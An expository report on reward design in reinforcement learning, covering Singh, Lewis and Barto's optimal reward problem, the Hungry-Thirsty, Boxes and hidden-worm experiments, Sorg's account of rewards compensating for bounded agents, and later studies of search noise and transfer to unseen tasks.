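# Designing reward functions for families of tasks, and where rewards come from

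## Rewards, tasks and learning agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. The agent may be a program playing a game, a robot or, in models borrowed from psychology, an animal. At each step the agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to find out which actions lead to more reward over time, including reward that arrives much later.

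A *reward function* is the rule that produces these numbers, and reward design is the problem of choosing that rule. The choice can seem simple, as when a designer rewards a chess program for winning. It is harder when the designer cares about the agent's performance over its whole lifetime, including the early period when it performs poorly, because the reward function that leads to the best lifetime performance may differ from the measure the designer uses to judge that performance. It is harder still when one reward function has to work for many related tasks, some of which the designer has never seen.

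In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed a general framework for this problem and tested it on simulated agents. One of their test worlds is small enough to describe in full and can illustrate all the basic terms.

### A world of 144 states

The world is a six-by-six grid, and walls with gaps in them divide it into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. The agent has six actions. It can try to move north, south, east or west, but a move sometimes fails and leaves it in place. It can also try to eat or drink. Eating works only in the food corner, and drinking only in the water corner. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst for about ten steps on average, because thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step afterwards. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, so it cannot stay at the food and keep eating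 indefinitely.

Researchers describe such a world as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts. The states here combine the agent's position with whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, giving 36 × 2 × 2 = 144 states. The agent chooses from a set of actions, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function in this example assigns a number r(s) to each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

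"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The grid is Markov only because the chance of thirst returning at each step doesn't depend on how long ago the agent drank. If thirst returned exactly ten steps after every drink, the state would also have to include the time since the last drink, and 144 states would no longer be enough.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The agent looks for a policy with a high *return*, the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

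Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Singh and his co-authors set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 90 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward a hundred steps away for about 37 per cent. The *value function* of a policy gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. A cell next to the food may carry no reward and still have a high value, because reward is close by.

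### Q-learning

An agent that knew the transition probabilities could calculate the best policy without taking a step. The agent in the grid starts out ignorant of them, and it learns by an algorithm called *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action, 144 × 6 = 864 entries in all. Each entry is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

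Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The bracket holds a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry for its current state, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random, so that it keeps trying actions whose entries are currently low.

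Suppose that the reward is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, that α is 0.1, and that every entry in the table starts at zero. (The real agents started with tiny random numbers.) After the first meal the agent is briefly in the state "at the food, not hungry". It receives a reward of 1 there, and only the entry for the action it takes in that state changes, rising to 0.1. At the second meal the entry for eating, which leads to that state, rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.0099. On the approach to the third meal the entry for stepping into the food corner rises to about 0.001. Each visit spreads nonzero values one step further back from the meal, until they reach the far side of the grid.

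If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the table is guaranteed to converge to the true values and the policy to the best one, but only in the limit. The agents in this grid lived for 75,000 steps, an average of about 87 corrections per table entry, unevenly spread. Every agent built so far is a *bounded agent*, meaning that its lifetime, memory or planning falls short of what it would need to maximise its reward.

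### Families of tasks

In the experiment, Singh and colleagues varied the locations of the food and water, which this report has so far treated as fixed. For each simulated life, they chose two of the four corners at random, put food in one and water in the other, and left them there until the life ended. This gives twelve possible worlds, all with the same walls and six actions. In every world, thirst returns and a thirsty agent cannot eat.

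Such a set of environments is a *task family*, and it usually comes with a probability for each member. Strictly, a Markov decision process includes its reward function, but the members of a task family are defined without one, and the designer gives them all the same function. "Task" also has another common meaning, used in some research on transfer between tasks, where the environment stays fixed and each task has its own reward function.

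*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), a longer article published a year later, adds two more families. The first replaces the food and water with two boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food, but after opening it the agent has to eat on the next step, before the food escapes. The boxes look alike, so there are six worlds, all equally likely. The second family uses a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the sequence of locations differs between members of the family. The agent cannot see the worm until it is standing on it, but the worm cannot be at a corridor end that the agent has checked since its last meal. The agent's history therefore contains information that its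 current observation lacks, so the world as the agent perceives it is not Markov.

Positions are the simplest thing to vary. A designer could also vary the number of agents that work together on the task, or the dynamics, so that thirst returns with probability 0.05 in one world and 0.3 in another.

Differences between tasks limit what a shared reward function can usefully depend on. A function that rewards the agent for standing in the north-east corner would lead it to the food in a quarter of the twelve worlds and mislead it in the rest, whereas "not hungry" and "not thirsty" mean the same thing in all twelve. The reward functions in the grid experiment therefore depended only on hunger and thirst, not position. Each consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of the two conditions. The agent had to learn for itself where the food was.

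### Reward, fitness and value

Ordinary speech would call several different quantities the agent's "goal". Most of the arguments about reward design depend on keeping them apart.

*Fitness* scores an agent's whole lifetime, taking the complete history of the agent in its world and returning one number. The term comes from biology, where evolution supplies the measure, but an engineer's score for a robot is also a fitness. The agent does not have to receive this number. In the grid, fitness is the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, so water contributes nothing to it directly. Fitness can take any form. Singh and colleagues stress that the discount factor γ is part of the agent's learning algorithm and not of fitness, so a meal at step 70,000 adds as much fitness as a meal at step 10.

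*Reward* is what the agent receives at each step, from a function that the designer chose before the agent's life began. That function may match fitness as closely as possible. If fitness were the number of children an animal has, a *fitness-based reward* could give one unit at each birth and nothing otherwise. In the grid, it rewards the agent for not being hungry. But the designer can also reward or penalize other things.

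*Value* is the agent's own forecast of future reward. It starts near zero, changes throughout the agent's life, and is specific to the world the agent lives in.

Suppose an experienced agent with a fitness-based reward is both hungry and thirsty, and it drinks. Its fitness does not increase, and its reward is zero because it is still hungry. But drinking has a high value, because it lets the agent eat a few steps later, which it could not do while thirsty. The agent can therefore learn to drink without being rewarded for drinking.

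Psychologists have names for this difference. *Primary reward* is built into the animal before its life begins, and the usual examples are eating, drinking and escaping from danger. *Secondary reward* is acquired. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, defines a secondary reinforcer as a stimulus that has become reinforcing through repeated pairing with a primary reinforcer, or with another secondary one. The reward function supplies the primary kind, and the value function supplies the secondary kind. The mechanism is easier to see with the Q-learning rule in another order:

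Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is now an error, the difference between the new estimate and the old one. It can be positive even when r is zero, if the action leads to a state more valuable than the agent expected. The agent then becomes more likely to repeat the action, just as if it had received a reward.

The two kinds of reward differ in how long they last. An animal stops caring about a secondary reinforcer unless it regularly meets it again together with the primary one. The same thing happens in the grid. If the food disappeared for good, the entries for drinking would sink back towards zero as the agent went on correcting them. If the four numbers of the reward function included a bonus for being not thirsty, the agent would go on collecting that bonus whether or not there was anything to eat. They differ at the start of life too. The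 bonus is there from the first drink, whereas the learned value of water has to travel back from a meal at the other end of the walk, and the agent must stumble on that meal first. (Rewards for curiosity and play, which psychologists call intrinsic, also count as primary on Barto's account, as they do not depend on earlier pairing with food or the like.)

### The critic

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, an agent and an environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back states and rewards. The environment contains a *critic*, the component that computes the reward from the state. The diagram makes it easy to picture reward as something the world supplies, like a pellet of food.

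Singh and colleagues, following a point in Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook, call this picture "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals, and conclude that all rewards are internal. A pellet is an object, but the signal that drives learning arises in the animal's brain, for instance in its dopamine system. The same pellet may produce a strong signal in a hungry rat and a weak one in a rat that has just eaten.

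This sounds as though it contradicts the diagram, where the critic stands outside the agent. Barto removes the difficulty by shrinking the agent. The "agent" of the theory is only the component of an animal or robot that does the reward-based learning. Its environment then has two parts: an external one, which is the world beyond the skin or casing, and an internal one, which includes the muscles, the level of thirst, the memory and the critic. The critic is outside the learner and inside the organism. A reward signal may follow a pat on the head, or water drunk in a state of thirst, or nothing external at all, as when somebody recalls a memory. (Some learning systems also contain an "adaptive critic", which is a different thing: it sits inside the learner and predicts return, so it produces values.)

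For animals, this is a fairly uncontroversial claim about physiology. For a computer program, it is largely a decision about where to draw the boxes, and Singh and colleagues grant that redrawing them leaves the framework materially unchanged. But the redrawn picture makes it harder to treat the reward as one more fact about the world. The rule that a thirsty agent cannot eat is a law of the grid, which the agent can discover, whereas the designer chose to make a meal worth 1. If the designer had chosen −1, the same algorithm would have learned equally well to avoid food.

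Reinforcement learning theory requires only that a reward function assign each state a number within some bound. It doesn't specify which number to choose. Barto regards this as an advantage because it let the theory develop without assumptions about how rewards arise, so the same algorithms can work with rewards for relieving hunger or satisfying curiosity. In the 2009 paper, he and his co-authors had also called it a weakness because it postpones the question of what reward functions are and where they come from.

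If every reward comes from a critic, and every critic had to be built, we need to know which reward function to build in and where existing critics came from. A common engineering rule is to reward only the final goal, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game. The thirsty agent suggests a reason to reward more than the final goal. Water matters in all twelve worlds, and the agent will waste part of its short life learning this unless that knowledge is built in. Evolution built the critics in animals. A machine's critic may come from numbers a person typed in, a formula, or another program that searched for a function that worked. Singh and colleagues address both questions with a single definition, which ranks reward functions by the fitness a given agent can be expected to reach with them across the task family.

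## The optimal reward problem

A designer who wants to compare two reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent can give each one to a copy of the agent, let the copies live many lives in the twelve worlds, and see which copy collects more fitness on average. In 2009 Singh and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition: the optimal reward function is the one, among those the designer is willing to consider, with the highest average. The 2010 article by Singh and colleagues gives it as an equation, which with some letters changed reads:

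r⋆ = arg max_{r ∈ R} 𝔼_{M ∼ P} 𝔼_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

In the equation, F is the fitness function, and F(h) is the score of one complete life, h. The expression ⟨A(r), M⟩ stands for agent A living in world M with reward function r. Moves fail and thirst returns at random, so the same agent in the same world can produce many different histories, and the inner expectation averages their scores. The outer expectation averages over the worlds in the task family, weighted by their probability under P. The arg max is the reward function r in the set R for which this double average is largest.

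The definition has few other restrictions. F can be any function of a whole history, and the family can be finite or infinite. In 2009 the family's members had to be Markov decision processes, but the 2010 version drops that condition, so the family can include the world with the hidden worm. The agent A can be a Q-learner, a planner or anything else that uses reward to guide its search for a good policy, and A includes all the agent's settings, such as its learning rate. The set R must contain the fitness-based reward, and the agent must be able to compute every function in R. In the 2009 version a reward could depend only on the agent's current state, but the 2010 version also lets it depend on features of the agent's past, so R can include a bonus for doing something the agent has not done lately.

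The definition doesn't specify how to find r⋆ either. Singh and his co-authors tried every candidate on a list. For each one, they drew a world at random, reset the agent's table, ran the agent for its lifetime and recorded its fitness, then averaged the fitness over many repetitions. They did this for a range of learning rates α and exploration rates ε, and scored each reward function by its best result. This gave the fitness-based rewards the settings that suited them best, which made the comparison fairer than a single fixed setting would have.

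The winning reward function is only the best of the candidates tested, as estimated from a limited number of lifetimes. Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that they care about reward functions that confer an advantage over others, and that none of their arguments requires a true global optimum.

### Two nested searches

The definition puts one search inside another. In the inner loop, the agent spends its life learning good values for the particular world it lives in, under a reward function it cannot change. In the outer loop, evolution or a designer changes the reward function between lives.

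Singh and colleagues hypothesize that in these loops the optimal reward function will capture what stays the same across the family, and the learned values will capture what is particular to one world. In the grid, the reward function should therefore reflect the importance of water, while each agent has to learn the way to it. The agent's own design also stays the same across the family, so under this hypothesis the optimal reward should reflect that design too, including its weaknesses.

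The experiments test only part of this. The reward functions on the list could not depend on the agent's position, so the search could not select one with a location built in, even if that would have helped. The interesting result is that the search selected a reward function that depends on thirst, although it could have selected one that does not.

### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 versions of the four-number reward function on agents that lived for 75,000 steps and gained fitness only when they were not hungry.

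The comparison covered three classes of reward function. A simple fitness-based reward gives a positive amount when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise. A general fitness-based reward gives c when the agent is not hungry and d when it is. If the agent is not hungry on n of its T steps, its total reward is cn + d(T − n), or dT + (c − d)n. Because T is the same for every agent, more reward means more fitness whenever c is larger than d. The third class restricts only the range of the reward values.

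The best general reward did much better than the best simple fitness-based reward, which did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the starting values in the agent's table explain the difference. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −0.01 for each step it is hungry. If it stays hungry forever, its return is −0.01/(1 − 0.99), or −1, but its table starts near zero. Each action it tries turns out worse than its starting value, so the agent moves on to the untried actions, which still have higher values. Researchers call this *optimistic initialisation*. An agent with the simple reward receives only zeros until its first meal, so it has to find that meal mostly through tiny random starting values and occasional random moves.

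Many of the unrestricted reward functions beat both fitness-based classes, and did so throughout the agent's life. The best had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. When the agent is also thirsty, its reward is a further 0.04 lower on each step, which Singh and colleagues call the thirst penalty. The bottom row gives a higher reward for a meal that leaves the agent thirsty, which looks odd, but the agent is fed for only one step at a time and is rarely thirsty on that step. The analysis leaves out the fed states because they are so infrequent.

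To see how much the thirst penalty matters, Singh and colleagues grouped the reward functions by the size of the penalty and plotted the highest average fitness in each group. A fitness-based reward has a thirst penalty of zero by definition. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based reward had a positive penalty, and fitness was highest at a penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties around that value did better than ignoring thirst.

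A larger penalty backfires because it makes drinking worth too much relative to eating. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps, so with a penalty of 0.04 per step it prevents about 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the reward for one meal. With a penalty of 0.4 it prevents about 4, as much as the reward for eight meals, and the agent may do best to stay by the water. Some reward functions in the experiment had this effect. Their agents were free of thirst far more often than the agent with the best reward function, but did not eat often enough.

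The penalty of 0.04 matters only relative to the reward for a meal, because a Q-learner whose table starts near zero behaves almost identically if the designer halves every reward. The sharpness of the peak depends partly on which values the designers included in the list.

Within each life, the agents learned what the reward function could not specify. In one policy that Singh and colleagues drew, the agent went back and forth along the corridor between its food and water. Its policy was mostly random in the rooms it seldom visited, because it had learned little about them.

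### The Boxes experiment

Drinking is still closely tied to eating. The Boxes experiment asks whether the search will also reward something that looks more like play.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions in a family of worlds with two boxes. After opening a box, the agent must eat on the next step or lose the food. The box is half-open during that step and fully open afterwards. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step and then contains food again. Each meal adds one to fitness. The reward functions could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes, which gives seven possible combinations.

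They ran the experiment under two conditions. In the *constant* condition the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the *step* condition it lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. No agent could gain any fitness during that half, whatever its reward function. These are the best reward functions for each condition:

| State of the agent and the boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
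|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

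In the constant condition, the best reward function gives the agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having a half-open box in front of it, before it has eaten anything. In the step condition, the value for a half-open box is negative, but it still works as a reward because the penalty for every other hungry state is five times as large.

The step condition shows most clearly why this helps. During the first half of life, the fitness-based reward is −0.01 on every step whatever the agent does, so every action has the same true value, −1, and the agent has no reason to treat a box differently from a wall. Under the best reward function, opening a box briefly raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01. The agent learns that boxes are worth opening and, as the values spread backwards through the table, how to reach them from other parts of the grid. When food appears at step 10,000, the agent is already going from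 box to box and only has to start eating. From then on, its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate. The agent with the fitness-based reward improves only gradually, because it still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

The agent with the best reward function settled into running back and forth and eating from both boxes, while the agent with the fitness-based one mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Running is better in most of these worlds because a box takes ten steps on average to close, and the other box is on average less than ten steps away. As with thirst, a reward function can encourage a behavior too strongly. Some functions on the list led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

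Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that running between the boxes would pay, and they chose the list of reward values after some experience with these worlds. The experiment therefore shows that a search can produce a reward for manipulating objects, when nobody has put one in by hand and it has no immediate effect on fitness. It can't show how often this would happen in worlds that nobody had arranged for the purpose. (Singh and colleagues also use the result to argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree.)

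### A guarantee that holds by definition

The optimal reward function never yields lower expected fitness than the fitness-based one, because the set R contains the fitness-based reward and the optimal reward is the member of R with the highest expected fitness. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a dissertation supervised by Singh and Lewis, notes that this holds even when the agent adds up its rewards differently from the designer, for example by discounting them when the designer does not.

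An obvious objection is that this is no discovery, because the best option in any set that includes the standard choice can't be worse than the standard choice. I think the objection is right about the guarantee.

The guarantee would still hold if no reward ever outperformed the fitness-based one. The experiments show how much better the best reward performs and what form it takes, neither of which follows from the definition.

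Sorg's own test world, Fish-or-Bait, shows how much both can vary. The agent is again a Q-learner in a six-by-six grid, with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1, but the agent can only catch a fish if it has carried a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward function at each length. He compared each one with the designer's own reward, after adding whichever constant worked best to all its values so that it could also benefit from optimistic initialisation.

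The agent with the searched reward did better at every lifetime length, but the difference was small up to 25,000 steps. The difference rose sharply at 26,000 steps, when that agent had enough time to learn to fish and profit from it. The agent with the designer's reward needed about 40,000 steps to reach that point. For longer lifetimes, the difference stayed at roughly 450 units, on totals of up to about 3,000.

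With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward function for these lifetimes strongly rewarded eating worms and penalized eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. From 26,000 steps on, the best function rewarded eating fish and penalized eating worms. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, which makes it harder to carry a worm without eating it, the switch came at a longer lifetime.

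So the winner depends on the agent as well as on the world. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same in a modified Hungry-Thirsty world with lives of 200 steps. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them, then changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The rankings were largely uncorrelated. Two of the functions, for instance, did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 and well with 0.8. A reward function that is optimal for one agent may be a poor choice for another in the same world, and the guarantee does not carry over. (The grid remains in use for research on reward design: *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had practitioners choose between reward functions for a modified version of it.)

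The guarantee also concerns true expected fitness, which a search can only estimate. When many candidates have noisy scores, the one with the highest score was probably lucky, an effect called the winner's curse. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) measured how such scores changed on retesting. The agents learned to solve small grid puzzles, and each candidate reward function added rewards for generic events, such as picking something up or opening a door, to the reward for solving the puzzle. One search method, CMA-ES, concentrated on regions where earlier candidates had done well, and another drew candidates at random. Each candidate's score came from three training runs on each of two puzzles.

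With ten fresh runs per puzzle, the top CMA-ES candidate's score fell from 0.707 to 0.587, and the scores of the other two finalists from that search also fell. Metoyer suggests the winner's curse as the reason, which is plausible, but the scores of the three finalists from the random search all rose, even though they too were chosen for high scores on a few runs. Luck is a less likely explanation in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, because the many reward functions that beat the fitness-based ones all penalised thirst.

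### One world that begins with a coin toss

In Sorg's version of the problem, the designer builds an agent for one environment rather than a family of tasks, so the equation needs only one average. He says this is equivalent to the original version, because a distribution of environments can be modelled as a single environment that starts with a random choice among them.

For the twelve grid worlds, the coin would be a twelve-sided die. The roll determines where the food and water are before the agent's first step, and the agent has to find them by walking around. Every history has the same probability as before, and fitness depends only on the history, so every reward function has the same expected fitness as before and the same one is still the best. The agent's observations no longer give the full state, because they leave out the result of the roll, but Sorg's definition allows for this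 by treating the whole history as the state.

The remark is mathematically correct, so anything proved about a single environment with hidden information also applies to a family of tasks. But it makes two things easy to miss.

The optimal reward is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fitness-based reward only on average over the distribution of worlds, so it can do worse in a particular world. Suppose the reward function can depend on position, and food is in the north-east corner in nine lifetimes out of ten. The search might well select a reward function that gives a bonus for standing in that corner, which would lead the agent away from its food in the tenth lifetime.

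The other problem is that the designer has to know what is on the die. A designer who searches by simulation can include only the worlds available to simulate. A held-out task is a side missing from the designer's die. It has no weight in the average that the search computes, so the search scores two reward functions equally if they differ only in how well they work on that task. The equivalence also holds for a larger die that includes the missing side, but the designer still can't compute the average for that die. The Boxes experiment could not reveal this problem because it contained no unseen world. Its results are averages over 200 sampled lives in only six possible worlds, or about 33 lives in each.

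Metoyer's study searched for rewards using two puzzles, then tested them on a third, in which the agent had to find a key in a set of rooms. On the third puzzle, the reward selected by CMA-ES beat the plain task reward, a standard novelty bonus, and the reward selected by random search. Tests on the first two puzzles had found no advantage for the CMA-ES reward over the random-search one. The transfer was modest. With the CMA-ES reward, the agent solved the third puzzle in 4 of 20 runs, whereas it solved all 20 with a hand-designed reward that referred to this puzzle's key and locked door.

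A smaller change to the world reduced performance more. Metoyer added an action to one of the two original puzzles that reset the agent's internal needs, which earned it immediate reward without bringing it closer to a solution. He then trained new agents with the CMA-ES reward. Their average success rate over training was 0.136, compared with 0.829 without the action. Agents trained on the original puzzle with the task reward alone did better than 0.136. The search space included that reward, as the candidate whose extra rewards are all zero.

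## Why a reward other than fitness can work better

A reward found by search may serve an agent better or worse than the fitness-based one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) propose in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a different reward can help only if the agent is bounded.

### The argument

Suppose a designer could build any agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from the history of observations and actions. One of these rules has the highest expected fitness. An agent following it still has to find out where the food is, but no other rule would balance looking for food and eating it better. An agent that perfectly maximised a fitness-based reward would do as well as that rule, so no other reward function could do better.

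Nobody can build such an agent for a world of any significant size. A bounded agent with the fitness-based reward will often miss the best behavior. Its behavior still depends on its reward, so a different reward function may lead the same agent to behavior with higher fitness.

A reward other than fitness may work better, but it isn't guaranteed to. Sorg points out in his dissertation that an agent that is poor at maximising fitness will generally be poor at maximising other things too. In the extreme case, an agent that picks every action at random collects the same fitness under every reward function.

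Sorg makes the comparison exact with four agents. A is the best agent the designer can actually build with the fitness-based reward, and C is the best one the designer can build when the reward is open to choice as well. B and D are their counterparts with no limits on the agent's design. C can't be worse than A, by the guarantee already described, and B is already optimal, so D adds nothing to it. In order of expected fitness:

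A ≤ C ≤ B = D

The gap between A and B is how much the designer loses because of the agent's limits. A better reward may recover all of that loss or none of it.

Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about human desires from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of its world would do best by valuing only its expected number of descendants. Valuing eating and sex for themselves helps an agent that lacks this understanding.

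### A planner that keeps returning to one corridor

The clearest failure of a fitness-based reward comes from the three-corridor world with the hidden worm, where the next worm is never in the corridor of the last meal. The agent here is a planner, and it counts what followed each of its actions to estimate the transition probabilities:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) is how many of those times s′ came next. After every step the agent computes the best policy for this estimated model, with no limit on how far it looks ahead, and breaks ties at random. Its weakness is that its state includes only its position, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm in its cell, and doesn't record which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

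Singh and colleagues let agents live for 10,000 steps in each of 200 sampled worlds. With the fitness-based reward the average agent ate 1.09 worms. An agent that acted at random ate 60.5, and the planner with the best reward function ate 408.7.

The agent's estimated model explains the first number. Before the first meal, the model contains no reward, so all actions tie and the agent wanders. Suppose it then finds a worm at the end of the top corridor. The model now gives some probability of finding a worm there and none of finding one anywhere else. The next worm is in another corridor, but the agent goes back to the top one, finds nothing, steps out and tries again. Each failure lowers the estimate, for instance from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, but never to zero. No worm can appear in the top corridor until the agent eats the one in the other corridor. Sorg's figures work out to fewer than two worms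 eaten per run of 200,000 steps.

Adding a constant to the reward, which helped the Q-learners, does nothing here, because this planner follows the same policy under every fitness-based reward. Singh and colleagues instead searched over rewards with two terms:

r(s, a) = β_F φ_F(s) + β_c φ_c(s, a, h), with φ_c(s, a, h) = 1 − 1/c(s, a, h)

The feature φ_F is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other feature, *inverse recency*, depends on c, the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. It is 0 when c is 1, 0.5 when c is 2, and 0.9 when c is 10, and it approaches 1 as c grows.

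The best coefficients were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for inverse recency, so a move the agent hasn't made in a long time earns almost seven times as much reward as eating. The recency bonus has to be large to outweigh the model's false predictions of food. It makes the agent search the corridors systematically, and the agent still eats when it finds a worm because eating adds to the reward. The bonus also grows back after every visit, so the agent never stops exploring. This would be wasteful in most learning problems, but it is useful here because the worm keeps moving.

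The best reward yields nearly seven times as many worms as random action. Random action is the more informative baseline because the fitness-based reward fails almost completely. The best reward achieves this without correcting the agent's mistaken model of the worms. However, the researchers knew what was wrong with the agent when they chose the inverse-recency feature, and the search determined only how much weight to give it.

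### Shallow planning and wrong models

Sorg and his co-authors also varied the size of a limit directly. They made the worm visible, so that the agent's observations were a complete state, but let the agent look only H steps ahead:

Q^H(s, a) = Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ max_b Q^(H−1)(s′, b) ], with Q⁰ = 0

The agent may need to look up to eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. A planner with a smaller H sometimes finds no food within its look-ahead, so all its actions tie under the fitness-based reward. Inverse recency breaks these ties in a way that works better than wandering.

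The researchers searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, every reward function produced random behavior. From depth 8 on, the fitness-based reward was optimal, as the argument predicts. The searched reward helped most at the depths in between, where agents could plan, but not far enough for the fitness-based reward to be optimal. At some of these depths, an agent using the searched reward matched or beat a fitness-based agent that planned two steps deeper.

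The agent's model is also inaccurate in two other worlds, for different reasons. To keep the model small, the agent predicts its next position from only its current position and its action. In the Dark Room, two neighboring cells look identical to the agent's location sensor. An agent with the fitness-based reward enters the room, comes out on the side where it entered, and tries again, because its model assigns some probability to coming out on the other side. In Windy World, a fan blows the agent away from wherever the worm is, so the agent's next position also depends on the worm's location. The agent keeps trying to push past the fan, although walking around it would be quicker.

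For these worlds Sorg used a reward with three terms. The first rewards eating. The second gives a small, fading bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried, without which it would never build a usable model. The third penalizes the agent for going where its model is inaccurate. Because moves fail at random, even a correct model can make wrong predictions, so the penalty uses a running average of recent errors, in which chance errors tend to cancel out and errors from a wrong model tend to persist.

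These are the results in worms per 1,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs of 200,000 steps:

| World | Random action | Fitness-based reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, worm out of sight | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark Room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Windy World | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the corridors, the reference agent remembers which ends it has checked and uses that knowledge to plan. In the other two worlds, the reference agent is the best of the agents that walk around the trouble spot, which is a lower standard. Sorg expects an unbounded agent to go through the dark room and do better.

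The rewards for the last two worlds were nearly interchangeable. Their weights for eating, model error and the fading bonus were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047 in the Dark Room, and 0.219, −0.975 and 0.048 in Windy World. With the Dark Room reward, the agent still ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in Windy World. With the weights rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05, it ate 89.6 in the Dark Room and 80.1 in Windy World. This makes sense if the reward compensates for a weakness of the agent, since both worlds used the same agent. Sorg calls the result small and preliminary, and both worlds had been built to make the same kind of model fail.

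### A deadline as a limit

A short lifetime also limits the agent, which explains why the best reward in the Fish-or-Bait world switched from favoring worms to favoring fish when the lifetime increased from 25,000 to 26,000 steps.

Sorg plotted the progress of an agent under each of these two rewards. Under the 25,000-step reward, it soon settled beside the worms and gained 0.04 at a steady rate. Under the 26,000-step reward, it took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, then gained faster and had overtaken the other agent's total by step 26,000. The learning algorithm and the world were the same in both cases, and only the deadline differed.

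The best reward function therefore depends on the agent, the environment and the time available. In the corridors, the fitness-based reward is enough for an agent that sees the worm and looks eight steps ahead, and nearly useless for one that looks ahead without limit but can't see the worm.

### Repairing the agent instead

One objection is that these are faults in the agent, so the designer should repair the agent and leave the reward alone. The results partly support this. In the corridors, the agent that remembered where it had looked ate 115.3 worms per 1,000 steps, while the forgetful agent with its improved reward ate 74.5. An agent that looked eight steps ahead needed no special reward.

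Sorg replies that repairs require computation, which is limited on the designer's machine. Planning over everything an agent might believe about hidden food usually involves far more states than planning over what the agent sees. A full look-ahead tree grows exponentially with its depth.

The right repair may also be unclear. Sorg and colleagues tested this with Acrobot, a standard problem they had not designed. An arm with two links hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent applies torque at the elbow to swing the tip above a line. Fitness depends on how many steps the agent takes to do this 50 times, with fewer being better. Joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so the Q-learner divides the range of each into k bins. With more bins, it can distinguish more situations, but what it learns in one carries over to fewer others, and the best k isn't obvious.

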